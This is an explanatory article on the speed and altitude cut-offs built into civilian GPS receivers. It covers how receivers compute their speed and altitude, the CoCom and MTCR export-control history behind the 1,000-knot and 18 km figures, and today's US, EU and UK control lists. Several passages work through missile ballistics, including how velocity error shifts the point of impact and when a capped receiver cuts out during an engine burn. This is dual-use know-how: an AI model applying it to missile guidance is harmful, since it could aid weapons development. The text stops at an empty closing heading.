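# GPS receiver speed and altitude limits as capability caps built into devices

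## What is the GPS speed and altitude limit?

Many civilian GPS receivers stop giving a position when they compute that they are moving faster than about 1,000 knots, flying higher than about 18 km, or both. GPS, the Global Positioning System, is the American satellite navigation system. GNSS is the general name for such systems, which also include Russia's GLONASS, Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou. A receiver computes its own position from the satellites' signals. Drivers and airline passengers never come near the limit, but people who fly rockets and high-altitude balloons sometimes do. Their receivers may work on the ground, stop giving a position partway through the flight, and start again on the way down.

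The signal is still there when this happens. The receiver's maker wrote the cut-off into its firmware, the stored software that runs a device's basic functions, because export rules treated receivers without one as possible parts for a ballistic missile. Engineers usually call it the CoCom limit, after a Cold War export committee, and sometimes the ITAR limit, after the American arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

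### The two thresholds

A knot is one nautical mile (1,852 metres) per hour, so the speed limit of 1,000 knots is 1,852 km/h, or 514 metres per second (m/s). The altitude limit of 60,000 feet is 18,288 metres. These figures were rounded to 515 m/s and 18 km in export lists.

Makers have copied the figures slightly differently. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, a support page from a seller of tracking radios, gives a ceiling of 18,000 metres for the Trimble Copernicus, a common receiver. *What does the GPS firmware do with the acceleration / speed*, from the chip-module vendor Inventek Systems, gives 60,000 feet, so Inventek's product keeps working for nearly 300 metres above the height at which the Copernicus stops.

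The important difference between receivers is whether they stop when they cross either threshold or only when they have crossed both. The Copernicus stops above 1,000 knots *or* above 18,000 metres, and according to Raveon it then resets repeatedly until it is back inside the limits. Inventek's firmware stops only when speed and altitude are too high at the same time. It also has a separate limit of 600 m/s at any altitude, a figure from later export rules. Make's *GPS Units Disable Themselves If They Go Faster Than 1,200 MPH* reports the same difference across the industry.

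Balloons show the difference best because they fly very high but never fast. Medium-sized latex balloons usually burst at 25 to 30 km (Singam, 2019, *Implementation of a Low-Cost Flight Tracking System for High-Altitude Ballooning*). By then the wind may have carried the balloon several kilometres from the launch site. The team cannot predict the landing point to within less than a few kilometres, and the payload often lands in trees or brush, so they depend on GPS to recover it. A receiver that cuts out when either limit is exceeded gives no position for the last 7 to 12 km of the climb, while one that cuts out only when both are exceeded reports its position throughout the flight.

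Many ordinary receivers do work above 18 km. David McGaw, systems engineer on a NASA balloon project called BARREL, wrote in *GPS at 60,000 feet* (2013), a post to a mailing list for precision-timing hobbyists, that his team flew commercial Trimble units to 120,000 feet, about 37 km. He also reported that his handheld Garmin had always worked on airliners at 40,000 feet and 500 miles per hour. He did not name the Trimble models, but the Copernicus is also a Trimble product, so the company seems to have sold both receivers that work above 18 km and receivers that don't. *GNSS Radio Occultation on Aerial Platforms with Commercial Off-The-Shelf Receivers* (2021) describes a longer test, in which an atmospheric-sensing instrument flew on two balloon flights from Page, Arizona, in the summer of 2020. The balloons stayed above 18 km, and the instrument recorded GPS, Galileo and BeiDou signals continuously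 for 120 hours.

### How a receiver computes its own speed and altitude

A GPS receiver already computes its speed and altitude, so it can apply the cut-off without a speedometer or altimeter. How it computes them explains why the limit is set where it is.

GPS satellites circle the Earth about 20,000 km up. Each carries an atomic clock and broadcasts a signal stamped with the time it was sent. Clynch (2003) explains in *The Global Positioning System* that the receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time, the difference between when it was sent and when it arrived, by the speed of light. A signal from directly overhead takes about 0.07 seconds to arrive. The satellite also sends data at a slow 50 bits per second, which the receiver can use to calculate where the satellite was when it sent the signal.

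If the receiver's clock were perfect, three such distances would fix its three coordinates. But the clock is a cheap crystal, and light covers 0.3 metres in a billionth of a second, so a clock that is wrong by a thousandth of a second puts every distance out by 300 km. The way round this is that the error is the same for all the satellites at any one moment. The receiver can treat it as one more unknown and use a fourth satellite to solve for it:

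$$\rho_i = \sqrt{(x_i-x)^2+(y_i-y)^2+(z_i-z)^2} + c\,b, \qquad i = 1,\dots,4$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the measured distance to satellite $i$, $(x_i, y_i, z_i)$ is that satellite's known position, $(x, y, z)$ is the receiver's position, $b$ is the error of its clock and $c$ is the speed of light. Four satellites give four equations for the four unknowns $x$, $y$, $z$ and $b$. Leick, in *How do GPS devices work?*, notes that surveyors call the result the navigation solution and that practically every receiver computes it, including inexpensive handheld ones. The result includes height as well as latitude and longitude.

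Velocity comes from the pitch of the signal. When a receiver moves towards a satellite, the radio wave reaches it at a slightly higher frequency, and when it moves away the frequency drops. This is the Doppler shift, familiar from a passing siren. On the main civilian frequency, 1,575.42 MHz, each metre per second of approach adds about 5.3 hertz, so a receiver flying straight at a satellite at 1,000 knots would measure a shift of about 2,700 hertz. The satellite's own motion adds a shift as well, and so does any drift in the receiver's clock. The total shift that the receiver measures is

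$$\Delta f_i = -\frac{f}{c}\,\Big[(\mathbf{v}_i-\mathbf{v})\cdot\mathbf{u}_i + c\,\dot b\Big]$$

where $f$ is the broadcast frequency, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the satellite's velocity, $\mathbf{v}$ is the receiver's, $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the direction from receiver to satellite and $\dot b$ is the rate at which the receiver's clock drifts. The receiver can work out $\mathbf{v}_i$ from the orbit data, so four satellites again give four equations, this time for three components of velocity and the drift.

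The receiver can redo the calculation from scratch at each measurement, typically once a second or faster. Penn State's *The Navigation Solution* points out that this is why it can follow a moving vehicle. In 2003 Clynch put the error of a $100 receiver at under 10 metres in position and under 10 centimetres per second in velocity, so the velocity error is less than one part in five thousand of the 514 m/s threshold.

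A working receiver always has accurate estimates of its speed and altitude. To enforce the limit, the firmware only has to compare them with two stored numbers before it passes the navigation solution to the user.

### What crosses the thresholds

The table sets typical figures for seven vehicles against both versions of the limit.

| Vehicle | Speed | Altitude | Stopped if either threshold is enough? | Stopped if both are needed? |
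|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | 30 m/s | ground level | no | no |
| Airliner | 220–250 m/s | 10–12 km | no | no |
| Concorde | about 600 m/s | 15–18 km | yes | only at its ceiling |
| Weather balloon | tens of m/s, with the wind | 25–30 km at burst | yes | no |
| Subsonic cruise missile | up to 250 m/s | often close to the ground | no | no |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km range | about 1,700 m/s when the engine stops | about 75 km at the top | yes | yes |
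| Satellite in low orbit | about 7,700 m/s | 400 km | yes | yes |

The missile figures follow from basic ballistics. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a body launched at 45 degrees with speed $v$ lands at a distance of $v^2/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, and rises to a quarter of that distance. A range of 300 km therefore requires a speed of about 1,700 m/s and gives a peak of 75 km. Even at the top of the arc, where it is slowest, the missile travels at 1,200 m/s. A real missile's figures will differ somewhat, but these are far above the thresholds.

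Together, the two limits separate rockets from nearly everything else that flies. Concorde is the one borderline case, because at 60,000 feet it was right at the altitude limit and already over the speed limit. The limits work less well separately, because an altitude limit alone also disables GPS receivers on weather balloons.

However a maker applies the test, a capped receiver works in a subsonic cruise missile from launch to impact, because the missile flies at the speed of an airliner and usually lower. No pair of speed and altitude limits can separate weapons from peaceful rockets, either. The MTCR, the missile-export group described below, says the technology in a space launcher is virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile. The test therefore cuts off receivers in student rockets and satellites as well as those in warheads.

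### Export controls, dual-use goods and control lists

An export control is a law under which certain goods, software or know-how may leave a country only with a government licence. Such laws cover weapons and, less obviously, dual-use goods. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) reserves that term for goods made mainly for civilian purposes that can also be used to develop or improve military equipment. A GPS receiver is a very clear example, because the calculation above is the same in a taxi and in a missile.

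Governments deal with this by publishing control lists. Each entry describes a kind of product and often adds a control parameter, a measurable property that triggers a licence requirement above a set value. On the MTCR's list, for example, a complete rocket that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km falls into Category I, where members start with a strong presumption of refusing the export. A rocket with the same range and a smaller payload falls into Category II, where members decide case by case. An exporter can tell from the data sheet whether an entry applies, without guessing what the buyer intends.

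The drawback is that manufacturers can also read the list and design products to fall just outside it, as they do with GPS receivers. In the late 1990s, the MTCR's list covered receivers able to provide navigation information above 515 m/s and above 18 km, so a receiver that stopped providing it there fell outside that test. A list entry of this kind determines which products need a licence, and manufacturers decide whether to sell one that does. Raveon is therefore simplifying when it tells its customers that the US Department of Commerce requires such limits in all exportable GPS products.

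### CoCom and the MTCR

Western states used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to limit exports to the communist world. It began in 1949, and by the end its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had no treaty basis or legal existence of its own. Delegates met in Paris to agree on technical specifications for three lists (industrial, atomic energy and munitions), which each member then put into national law in some form. Decisions required consensus, so any member could veto another's exports, and the United States was the most likely to do so. The committee lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Its members agreed on 16 November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a looser body whose 33 founders included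 Russia and in which no member can veto another's exports. According to the Arrangement's history, CoCom's members kept using the old lists nationally until a successor was ready. The Arrangement's own lists took effect in November 1996.

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR, in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They later widened the aim to chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR now has 35 members, including Russia since 1995 and India since 2016, but not China. CoCom targeted particular countries, whereas the MTCR targets a kind of weapon regardless of the buyer, and its guidelines also apply to trade between members. Like CoCom, it is not a treaty. It imposes no binding obligations and has no secretariat and no means of checking compliance.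 Members undertake to require a licence for exports of items on a common list, and each does so under its own law and at its own discretion. The "CoCom limit" is named after CoCom, but its two numbers match an entry on the MTCR's list.

### Limits on the signal, on the sale and in the device

A government that worries about satellite navigation in the wrong hands can also degrade or encrypt the signal. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the United States deliberately gave civilian users a less accurate position for years, until a presidential order ended the practice in May 2000. The *SPS Performance Standard* (2020), the official specification of the civilian service, confirms that it is discontinued. The military still has a separate encrypted service that only receivers with the right keys can use. Measures like these affect everyone who lacks a key, whether they are farmers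 or missile crews. Users had also found a way around Selective Availability well before it ended. Clynch writes that differential GPS, in which a receiver at a known location measures the error and broadcasts corrections, had essentially cancelled it out.

The operators of GPS could not enforce a speed limit through the satellites, because GPS is a one-way broadcast. The satellites transmit, any number of receivers can listen, and the receivers send nothing back. The operators therefore cannot tell how many receivers are in use or how fast any of them is moving.

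Licensing the sale lets an official check the buyer and the stated purpose, which no receiver can do, but the official checks only once. After the receiver has crossed the border, the licence does not control where it goes next or what someone attaches it to.

A limit built into a GPS receiver applies whenever the receiver is in use, even after it is resold. The limit affects only flights that exceed it, so the millions of people who stay below it lose nothing. It is also the only one of these measures that operates where the speed is computed. But it works only if the maker included it and the firmware remains as the maker wrote it, and it applies regardless of who is flying or why.

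## Where did 1,000 knots and 18 km come from?

The limits of 1,000 knots and 18 km were on the MTCR's list by 1994, and one account from the time credits them to the American companies that made the receivers. The usual story, that CoCom picked the numbers during the Cold War to keep GPS out of Soviet missiles, is probably wrong. CoCom did control GPS receivers, but the rules it adopted in 1991 seem to have contained no speed or altitude limit.

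There is little record of where these limits came from. Weeden (2025) notes in a history of GPS policy that people have written much less about the policy decisions behind GPS than about its technology. Even less has been written about the limits, which appear in a line in the annex to a missile agreement.

### A photocopied briefing from 1991

The account is a short briefing on export rules for GPS equipment. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center copied it into a discussion on Usenet, a network of public message boards that predates the web, after another participant claimed that GPS had no altitude or speed limits.

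The briefing describes a change in CoCom's rules on 1 September 1991. Until then, exporting a GPS receiver required an individual licence from the US Commerce Department unless the receiver used the civilian frequency and code and had no means of decryption, no caesium clock and no null-steerable antenna. (Such an antenna turns a blind spot towards a jammer so that the receiver can still pick up the satellites.) From that date, companies could export GPS equipment under a general licence unless it had encryption or a null-steerable antenna. As the briefing describes them, neither the old rule nor the new one included a speed or altitude limit.

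According to the briefing, the US GPS industry proposed limits of 515 m/s (1,000 knots) and 18 km (60,000 feet) to MTCR governments, to separate receivers for "normal commercial use" from receivers that could guide a ballistic missile. The writer understood that the MTCR had added the limits to its criteria, and expected it to settle a timetable by the end of the year.

This is weak evidence. The engineer was working from a photocopy that he said came from "who-knows-where", though he found it believable. He gave no author or date for it. Its writer seems to have been close to the industry, and so had a reason to exaggerate the industry's part. The writer also misdescribes the MTCR as a body that would restrict exports to the Middle East, Southeast Asia and "other areas", when its guidelines apply to every destination.

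The contents do fit 1991, though. The list of countries under CoCom's controls includes the Soviet Union, which dissolved that December, and omits East Germany, which ceased to exist in October 1990. The list of MTCR members contains the first fifteen states to join but not Austria, the sixteenth. The September rules "will go into effect" in one paragraph and have already done so in another. This looks like a hurried update of an older draft, and someone inventing the text later would probably have avoided the inconsistency.

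The engineer added that his laboratory's Trimble receivers had come with limits of about 20,000 metres and 400 m/s, or roughly 800 knots. At least one maker had therefore built in a cut-off that matched neither of the proposed figures. If those units were older than the briefing, the industry was offering governments a kind of limit it already knew how to build.

### What other records confirm

The part about CoCom is well supported. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost, Lachow and colleagues, 1995), a study by the research institute RAND for the White House, describes a Commerce Department revision with the same date and the same exceptions. Civilian receivers became "general destination items", while military receivers, encryption devices and null-steerable antennas stayed under strict control. Before the change, American makers needed a licence in advance for 50 to 60 percent of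 their exports, but afterwards they exported 80 percent of their receivers and other products without one.

Pace and colleagues also confirm that the makers were organised. Before the 1991 revision, a group of them feared that foreign competitors had an unfair advantage because they faced fewer restrictions. They began working together on export problems and in the process formed the US GPS Industry Council. By the council's own figures, exports made up 45 to 50 percent of American makers' sales by the mid-1990s. The makers therefore had a motive to propose the limits, and they were forming a body that could have done so at the right time. But the RAND account of the revision includes no speed or altitude figure and no talks with MTCR governments, so the claim that the industry proposed the numbers still depends on the photocopy.

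The units are a small clue to the origin of the figures, which are round only in knots and feet, the units of aviation. The metric versions are conversions, and 1,000 knots is 514.4 m/s, so 515 m/s isn't the nearest whole number. Both the MTCR's list and the briefing use "nautical miles/hour" where most people would write "knots". Somebody probably copied from somebody else, but it is unclear from the notation who wrote the figures down first.

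### The wording that followed

The figures are in the avionics section of the MTCR's annex of 1 July 1994, and the June 1996 annex kept the same wording. The entry covers satellite navigation receivers "capable of providing navigation information" at speeds above 515 m/s (about 1,000 knots) *and* altitudes above 18 km. It also covers receivers designed or modified for large drones and cruise missiles, at any speed.

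The heading above the entry limits the whole item to equipment "designed or modified" for the large rockets and drones in the MTCR's Category I. A receiver therefore has to meet a test of purpose as well as a test of capability. The annex defines equipment as "capable of" a task if it is suitable for it, whatever its maker intended. Equipment is "designed or modified" for a task if it was developed with specified properties that make it fit for that task, even if it has other uses. The annex's example is a titanium-coated pump that was designed for a missile but also works with corrosive fluids.

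A lawyer could argue either way about whether an ordinary surveying receiver without a cut-off was "designed" for a missile. Putting a cut-off in the firmware avoided the question.

The American version drops the heading about rockets. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), the official compilation of US rules, Category XV of the US Munitions List covers spacecraft and includes an entry for GPS receivers designed to produce navigation results "above 60,000 feet altitude and at 1 ...". Goods on the list legally count as arms, so a receiver with this one characteristic was a munition regardless of buyer or purpose, and its exporter had to deal with the State Department. Receivers outside the entry fell under the Commerce Department, which by then let most civilian models be exported freely. An American maker could therefore change its product from an arms export to an ordinary one with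 a few lines of firmware.

It is unclear when the American entry began. The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1993) shows that Category XV existed by July of that year and that officials were still reviewing which space items belonged in it. The department then amended the list eight times by April 1999. The wording was still in force in 2012, when Inside GNSS's *U.S. Satellite Export Policy Report Retains GPS Restrictions* quoted it. The State Department moved its GPS controls to another category at the end of 2016, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016). The MTCR's control now uses a speed of 600 m/s, according to a 2022 briefing from the same office.

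The table shows which features of a GPS receiver brought it under special control in each set of rules. The first two rows are based on the 1991 briefing.

| Rules | Encryption | Null-steerable antenna | Speed and altitude | Design for large drones or cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, before September 1991 | yes | yes | no | no |
| CoCom, from September 1991 | yes | yes | no | no |
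| MTCR annex, 1994 | no | no | yes | yes |
| US Munitions List, 2002 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Why "CoCom limit" is a misleading name

The bottom row of the table may explain the name. The American list put CoCom's tests and the MTCR's tests in a single entry, so an engineer reading it could not tell which group had supplied which test. Both sets of rules also reached the makers at about the same time, in 1991, and CoCom was much older and better known than the MTCR. This is a guess, but the confusion is real. Raveon, the radio seller, uses CoCom's name for a limit that it attributes to the US Commerce Department.

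The limit's purpose doesn't fit CoCom either. Wallerstein and Snyder write in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that the United States and its allies set up CoCom to coordinate a strategy of "technology denial" against the Soviet bloc. By 1991 the Soviet Union had been building nuclear missiles for decades. Pace and colleagues point out that it had never needed GPS for them, and it also had GLONASS. A speed limit on exported American receivers would have done very little to hold it back. The limit makes much more sense against a country trying to build its first accurate missile, and such countries were the MTCR's concern.

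American officials also kept the two kinds of control separate. A U.S. House of Representatives report from the late 1990s classifies the items on the MTCR's list as "foreign policy controls" and treats the regime separately from CoCom's successor.

The limit remained in use after CoCom closed in March 1994. In October 1996, Adams (1996) replied on the Cypherpunks mailing list to someone who had been reading the specifications of a new GPS receiver. The receiver worked up to 60,000 feet and 1,000 nautical miles per hour, and the small print listed versions "in the U.S." for up to 25,000 nautical miles per hour, which is above Earth's escape velocity.

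### What worried governments after the Gulf War

The briefing dates from a few months after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fired dozens of Scud-type ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The missiles were inaccurate, but they alarmed governments that had associated missile attacks mainly with the superpowers. In January 1993, the MTCR's members extended their guidelines to cover chemical and biological weapons.

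The war was also the first major test of GPS in combat. Pace and colleagues report that the Pentagon bought 10,000 receivers from Trimble and 3,000 from Magellan, and that close to 90 percent of the receivers in the war were commercial models. The United States turned off Selective Availability, which deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so that its troops could get more accurate positions from civilian receivers.

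Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* warned in 1996 that potential adversaries might be planning to exploit GPS after seeing how American forces had used it. A commercial receiver that could guide a tank company across a desert might also help guide a Scud missile.

In a 1995 study, Pace and colleagues estimated that GPS would make the Scud and North Korea's No Dong 1 missile 20 to 25 percent more accurate, "but to no appreciable effect". They called GPS "a facilitator, not a driver, of missile proliferation" and worried more about cruise missiles, which a speed limit does not affect. The MTCR had written the two figures into its annex before the study came out.

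### The trajectory of a 300 km missile

The MTCR's standard missile has a range of 300 km. To see how the two figures relate to it, take a body that leaves flat ground at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$, with constant gravity $g$ and no air. Its horizontal speed stays at $v\cos\theta$. Its vertical speed starts at $v\sin\theta$ and drops by $g$ every second, so the body reaches its highest point after $v\sin\theta/g$ seconds and lands after twice that time. Its range $R$ and peak height $H$ are then

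$$R = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g}, \qquad H = \frac{v^2 \sin^2\theta}{2g}$$

An angle of 45 degrees gives the longest range for a given speed, and there the formulas reduce to

$$v = \sqrt{gR}, \qquad H = \frac{R}{4}$$

For 300 km, this gives the speed of 1,700 m/s and the altitude of 75 km shown in the earlier table. These are more than three times the speed limit and four times the altitude limit.

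By the same formulas, a launch speed of 515 m/s gives a range of 27 km, and a peak of 18 km corresponds to a range of 72 km. An artillery rocket with a range of 50 km therefore exceeds the speed limit but not the altitude limit, and a receiver that stops only when both are exceeded would work for the whole flight. A rocket with a range over 72 km exceeds both at once, because even at the top of a 72 km flight, where the rocket is slowest, it is still moving at about 590 m/s.

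In theory, a missile could get around the altitude limit by flying a flatter path that stays below 18 km. To cover 300 km that way, it would have to launch at about 13 degrees and 2,550 m/s, which takes more than twice the energy, and it would spend the whole flight in much thicker air.

The model ignores the curve of the Earth, which changes the required speed by only about 1 percent at this range, and air resistance, which raises it. Its biggest simplification is that the missile gets all its speed at launch, whereas a real engine burns for a minute or so. If the engine instead burns for 60 seconds and pushes the missile along a straight line at 45 degrees with steady acceleration, a range of 300 km requires a speed of about 1,530 m/s when the engine stops. The missile is then at a height of about 32 km, and it peaks at about 92 km. These figures are still far above both limits.

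The burn matters for another reason. A simple ballistic missile can steer only while its engine is running, and after that its path is fixed. Where it lands depends on its velocity at that moment. From $R = v^2/g$, a small error $\Delta v$ in the speed shifts the point of impact by

$$\Delta R \approx \frac{2v}{g}\,\Delta v$$

which for a 300 km missile is about 350 metres for each metre per second. A cheap receiver that measures velocity to within 10 centimetres per second would cut this part of the error to about 35 metres. By comparison, the MTCR puts a complete guidance set in its most sensitive category if half the missiles would land within 10 km of the target at that range. If speed were the only source of error, that would allow a mistake of nearly 30 m/s. Speed is not the only source, of course, which helps to explain why the RAND estimate of the overall gain was so modest.

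In the 60-second model, the missile passes 515 m/s after about 20 seconds and 18 km after about 45. A receiver with the cut-off therefore stops working before the engine does, whether its maker applies the cut-off when either limit is exceeded or only when both are. In the second case, it stops with 15 seconds of thrust left and the missile yet to gain nearly 400 m/s, just when an accurate velocity would be most useful.

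This also limits how high the altitude figure could have been. At 40 km, the cut-off would have come after the engine had stopped, too late to matter. Any altitude limit from 18 km to about 30 km would have worked against this missile, and the speed limit could have been twice as high. The industry's figures are at the bottom of these ranges, just above civil aviation. That was a sensible choice if makers wanted a rule that governments would accept and hardly any customers would notice.

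### Concorde and the word "and"

Concorde exceeded 1,000 knots on every Atlantic crossing, so the industry cannot have chosen that figure as a speed that no airliner reached. Concorde stayed within the restriction only because its ceiling was exactly the altitude limit of 18 km.

Any link between the 60,000-foot figure and Concorde may be a coincidence. The briefing doesn't mention the aircraft, and 60,000 feet is a round number that is also the top of Class A airspace, the layer over the United States in which airliners cruise. Concorde's owners also didn't strictly need a limit that accommodated it, because a note in the MTCR's annex lets countries export avionics of this kind as part of a manned aircraft or as spare parts for one.

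The coincidence shows how much depends on whether a receiver stops working when it exceeds both limits or either one. The briefing lists the speed and the altitude as two numbered items with no word between them, but the MTCR's annex and the Munitions List join them with "and". Under that wording, a Concorde pilot could have used an ordinary capped receiver all the way to New York. A receiver that stops at either limit would have gone blank for most of the crossing.

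## What do export rules require today?

The export lists of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require a licence to export certain GPS receivers. They do not require makers to build in a cut-off, though doing so can sometimes remove the need for a licence. The threshold has changed since the 1990s and is now a speed of 600 m/s, with no altitude figure. It applies only to receivers designed or modified for use in the air.

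### The old and new MTCR texts

All three lists follow the MTCR list. The latest version of that list is the Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), dated 14 March 2024. The table compares its entry on satellite navigation receivers (item 11.A.3) with the July 1994 entry, which accompanies the U.S. Government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993).

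| | July 1994 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite systems | GPS and similar systems | GPS, GLONASS, Galileo, BeiDou and regional systems such as India's NavIC |
| Purpose of the receiver | use in a large rocket or drone | use in a large rocket or drone, or any airborne use |
| Speed | above 515 m/s | above 600 m/s |
| Altitude | above 18 km | no test |
| Decryption of government signals | no test | yes |
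| Special anti-jam features | no test | yes |

The entry also combines its tests differently. In 1994, it covered a receiver for a large rocket (one that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km) only if the receiver worked above both thresholds. Now it covers any receiver for such a rocket, whatever speed the receiver works at. It also covers a receiver for anything else that flies if the receiver works above 600 m/s, decrypts military or government signals, or has special anti-jam features. A note exempts equipment for commercial and civil services from the decryption and anti-jam tests, so only the speed test applies to an ordinary civilian aviation receiver.

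The speed threshold went up, but the entry now covers receivers for smaller rockets. The old pair of thresholds excluded rockets with a range under 72 km. By the same formulas, a rocket exceeds 600 m/s if its range is more than about 37 km, so a receiver that can work throughout the flight of an artillery rocket with a 50 km range now meets the performance test.

The March 2024 MTCR annex was still current in late 2025, when the EU used it to update its own list that year. The annex changed only one item from the previous version, an entry on a type of steel. The slow pace may be because the MTCR decides by consensus and Russia is a member. The European Commission (2025) attributes the small number of changes across export control groups in 2024 to difficulty reaching agreement with Russia after its attack on Ukraine.

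### When 515 m/s became 600 m/s

MTCR members probably made the change at their annual meeting in Warsaw in September 2002. The evidence is *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations Based on the 2002 Missile Technology* (2003), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules for dual-use goods and copies MTCR decisions into them. The document contains the 600 m/s test with no altitude figure and marks the new wording as a change to the MTCR's annex.

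The rules issued before and after it help to fix the date. Five months earlier, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations Related to the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2003) had brought the regulations in line with the annex of October 1999. (MTCR members had rearranged that annex to match the structure of the old CoCom list, which probably made the two groups easier to confuse.) The rule's summary of changes, which the Bureau did not present as complete, does not mention the receiver entry. Neither the changes from the 2004 meeting that Gearity (2005) lists nor those in the Bureau's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations Based on the 2006 Missile Technology* (2007) affect receivers.

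Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) later revised the item on GPS receivers. Murphy (2017) reported one revision on the MTCR's website in July 2017 and another that October. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2023) also marks a change to the item. But the item's speed threshold was 600 m/s in 2003 and still 600 m/s in 2024.

The reason for the change is harder to find. The Bureau described its new entry only as "reformatted to clarify description of items covered", although it set a new speed limit. A State Department official who discussed the Warsaw meeting with the Arms Control Association the following month talked about new definitions of range and payload.

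The drafters seem to have started from metric units this time, because 600 is a round number in metres per second, whereas the old limit was round in knots. The Bureau's conversion to 1,165 nautical miles per hour is also slightly too low.

Simple physics also suggests why members could do without the altitude figure. If we ignore the air, a body that coasts straight up to height $h$ must start at a speed of

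$$v = \sqrt{2gh}$$

which for 18 km is 594 m/s. A rocket that coasts past the old altitude limit has therefore usually passed the new speed limit on the way. For such rockets the altitude test added almost nothing, and it excused fast vehicles that stayed low. This may be why members dropped it, but it is a guess. They may also have wanted to leave room for Concorde, which cruised at about 600 m/s and was still in service in 2002.

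### How the American rules caught up

The change made little difference to American makers for another 13 years. Under a note to the Bureau's 2003 entry, the State Department, rather than the Commerce Department, licensed every receiver the entry described. The State Department's own test still used the old pair of thresholds. That test appears in the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 7* (2001) and stayed on the Munitions List until the 2016 reform.

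Two different speed tests were therefore in use at once, and a receiver could pass either one and fail the other:

- Take a receiver that stops only above 1,000 knots *and* 60,000 feet. It passes the State Department's test, but it still works at 700 m/s and 10 km, so if its maker designed it for aircraft it fails the MTCR's.
- A receiver that stops at 590 m/s whatever its altitude passes the MTCR's test. But it still works at 550 m/s and 20 km, so it fails the State Department's.

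A maker could pass both by combining the old pair of limits with a separate limit of 600 m/s at any altitude, as Inventek's firmware does.

In October 2016, the two departments published matching rules that left mainly military receivers on the Munitions List and moved others to the Commerce Department's list. As of July 2026, eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* (2026), the government's online edition, has four kinds of satellite navigation receiver:

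- receivers specially designed for military applications
- GPS receivers specially designed to encrypt or decrypt the protected military signals
- receivers specially designed to work with certain advanced anti-jam antennas
- receivers specially designed for rockets, missiles or drones that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km.

On the U.S. Munitions List, the 600 m/s threshold is used only to decide whether a military receiver for airborne use also counts as missile technology, which it does if it works above that speed. A civilian receiver is no longer classed as a munition just because it works at high speed and altitude.

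Three entries on the Commerce Department's list matter here. The wording below comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Military Electronic Equipment and Other Items* (2018). *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022), a government briefing, gives the same tests.

| Entry | Receivers | Licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 7A005 | those with adaptive antennas, which can cancel out a jammer | every country except Canada |
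| 7A105 | those that meet the MTCR's tests, including 600 m/s for airborne use | missile technology controls, with few exceptions |
| 7A994 | most commercial GPS receivers | anti-terrorism controls only |

Entry 7A005 mentions receivers that decrypt government signals, but the State Department licenses those. Some receivers that match 7A105 are also on the Munitions List, so an exporter has to check that list first.

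The 2018 rule corrected a mistake made in 2016, when the State Department released receivers with adaptive antennas and the Bureau forgot to add them to its own list. The correction took more than two years, and the Bureau expected it to bring in only 12 licence applications a year.

### The EU and UK lists

The EU has a single list of dual-use goods for all its members, Annex I to Regulation 2021/821. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* reports that the latest version came into force on 15 November 2025. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) names the March 2024 annex as its source for missile technology.

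The EU list uses the same numbering as the American one. Entry 7A005 covers adaptive antennas and decryption for government use. Entry 7A105 contains the MTCR's tests, which include a speed threshold of 600 m/s for airborne receivers but no altitude threshold. The main difference in 7A105 is that the EU lists space launchers, sounding rockets and drones where the American text uses "missiles".

The United Kingdom inherited its dual-use list from the EU and has kept the same two entries, with the same speed threshold. In the British control lists of 16 December 2025, the explanatory notes around the UK Government's *UK Military List* (2025) still refer to Regulation 428/2009, which the EU has since replaced.

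An exporter in Paris, London or California therefore faces nearly the same speed test. Licensing can still differ, because members of the Missile Technology Control Regime don't decide on exports as a group, according to its *MTCR Handbook* (2017).

### Does any rule require a cut-off?

Each of these entries describes a product, and anyone who wants to export a product that fits the description must apply for a licence. The entries don't require makers to build in a cut-off. A maker of fast receivers can add one and export them more freely, or leave it out and apply for a licence. It can also sell receivers without a cut-off at home, because the licence requirement covers only exports. Under these rules it is an offence to export a listed receiver without permission, but not to make one.

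A GPS receiver without a built-in limit may be exportable with a licence, and the 600 m/s test doesn't apply if its maker designed it for cars or ships. Raveon therefore repeats a common mistake when it claims that every exportable receiver must have a limit.

The claim that the law requires a cut-off was closer to the truth before the 2016 reform. The old American test made no exception for receivers designed for use on the ground, and exporting a receiver without a cut-off required an arms export licence. A company selling cheap receivers worldwide could hardly apply for a licence with every foreign order, so in practice it had to add the cut-off. Its engineers could easily have come to see this as a legal requirement, although no law required it.

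None of the current entries includes an altitude test, so an 18 km cutoff serves no purpose under these lists. Even the old wording never required a receiver to stop working because of altitude alone, so balloonists whose receivers cut out at 18 km are losing their position to a limit that was stricter than the old rules.

### How hard must the cut-off be to remove?

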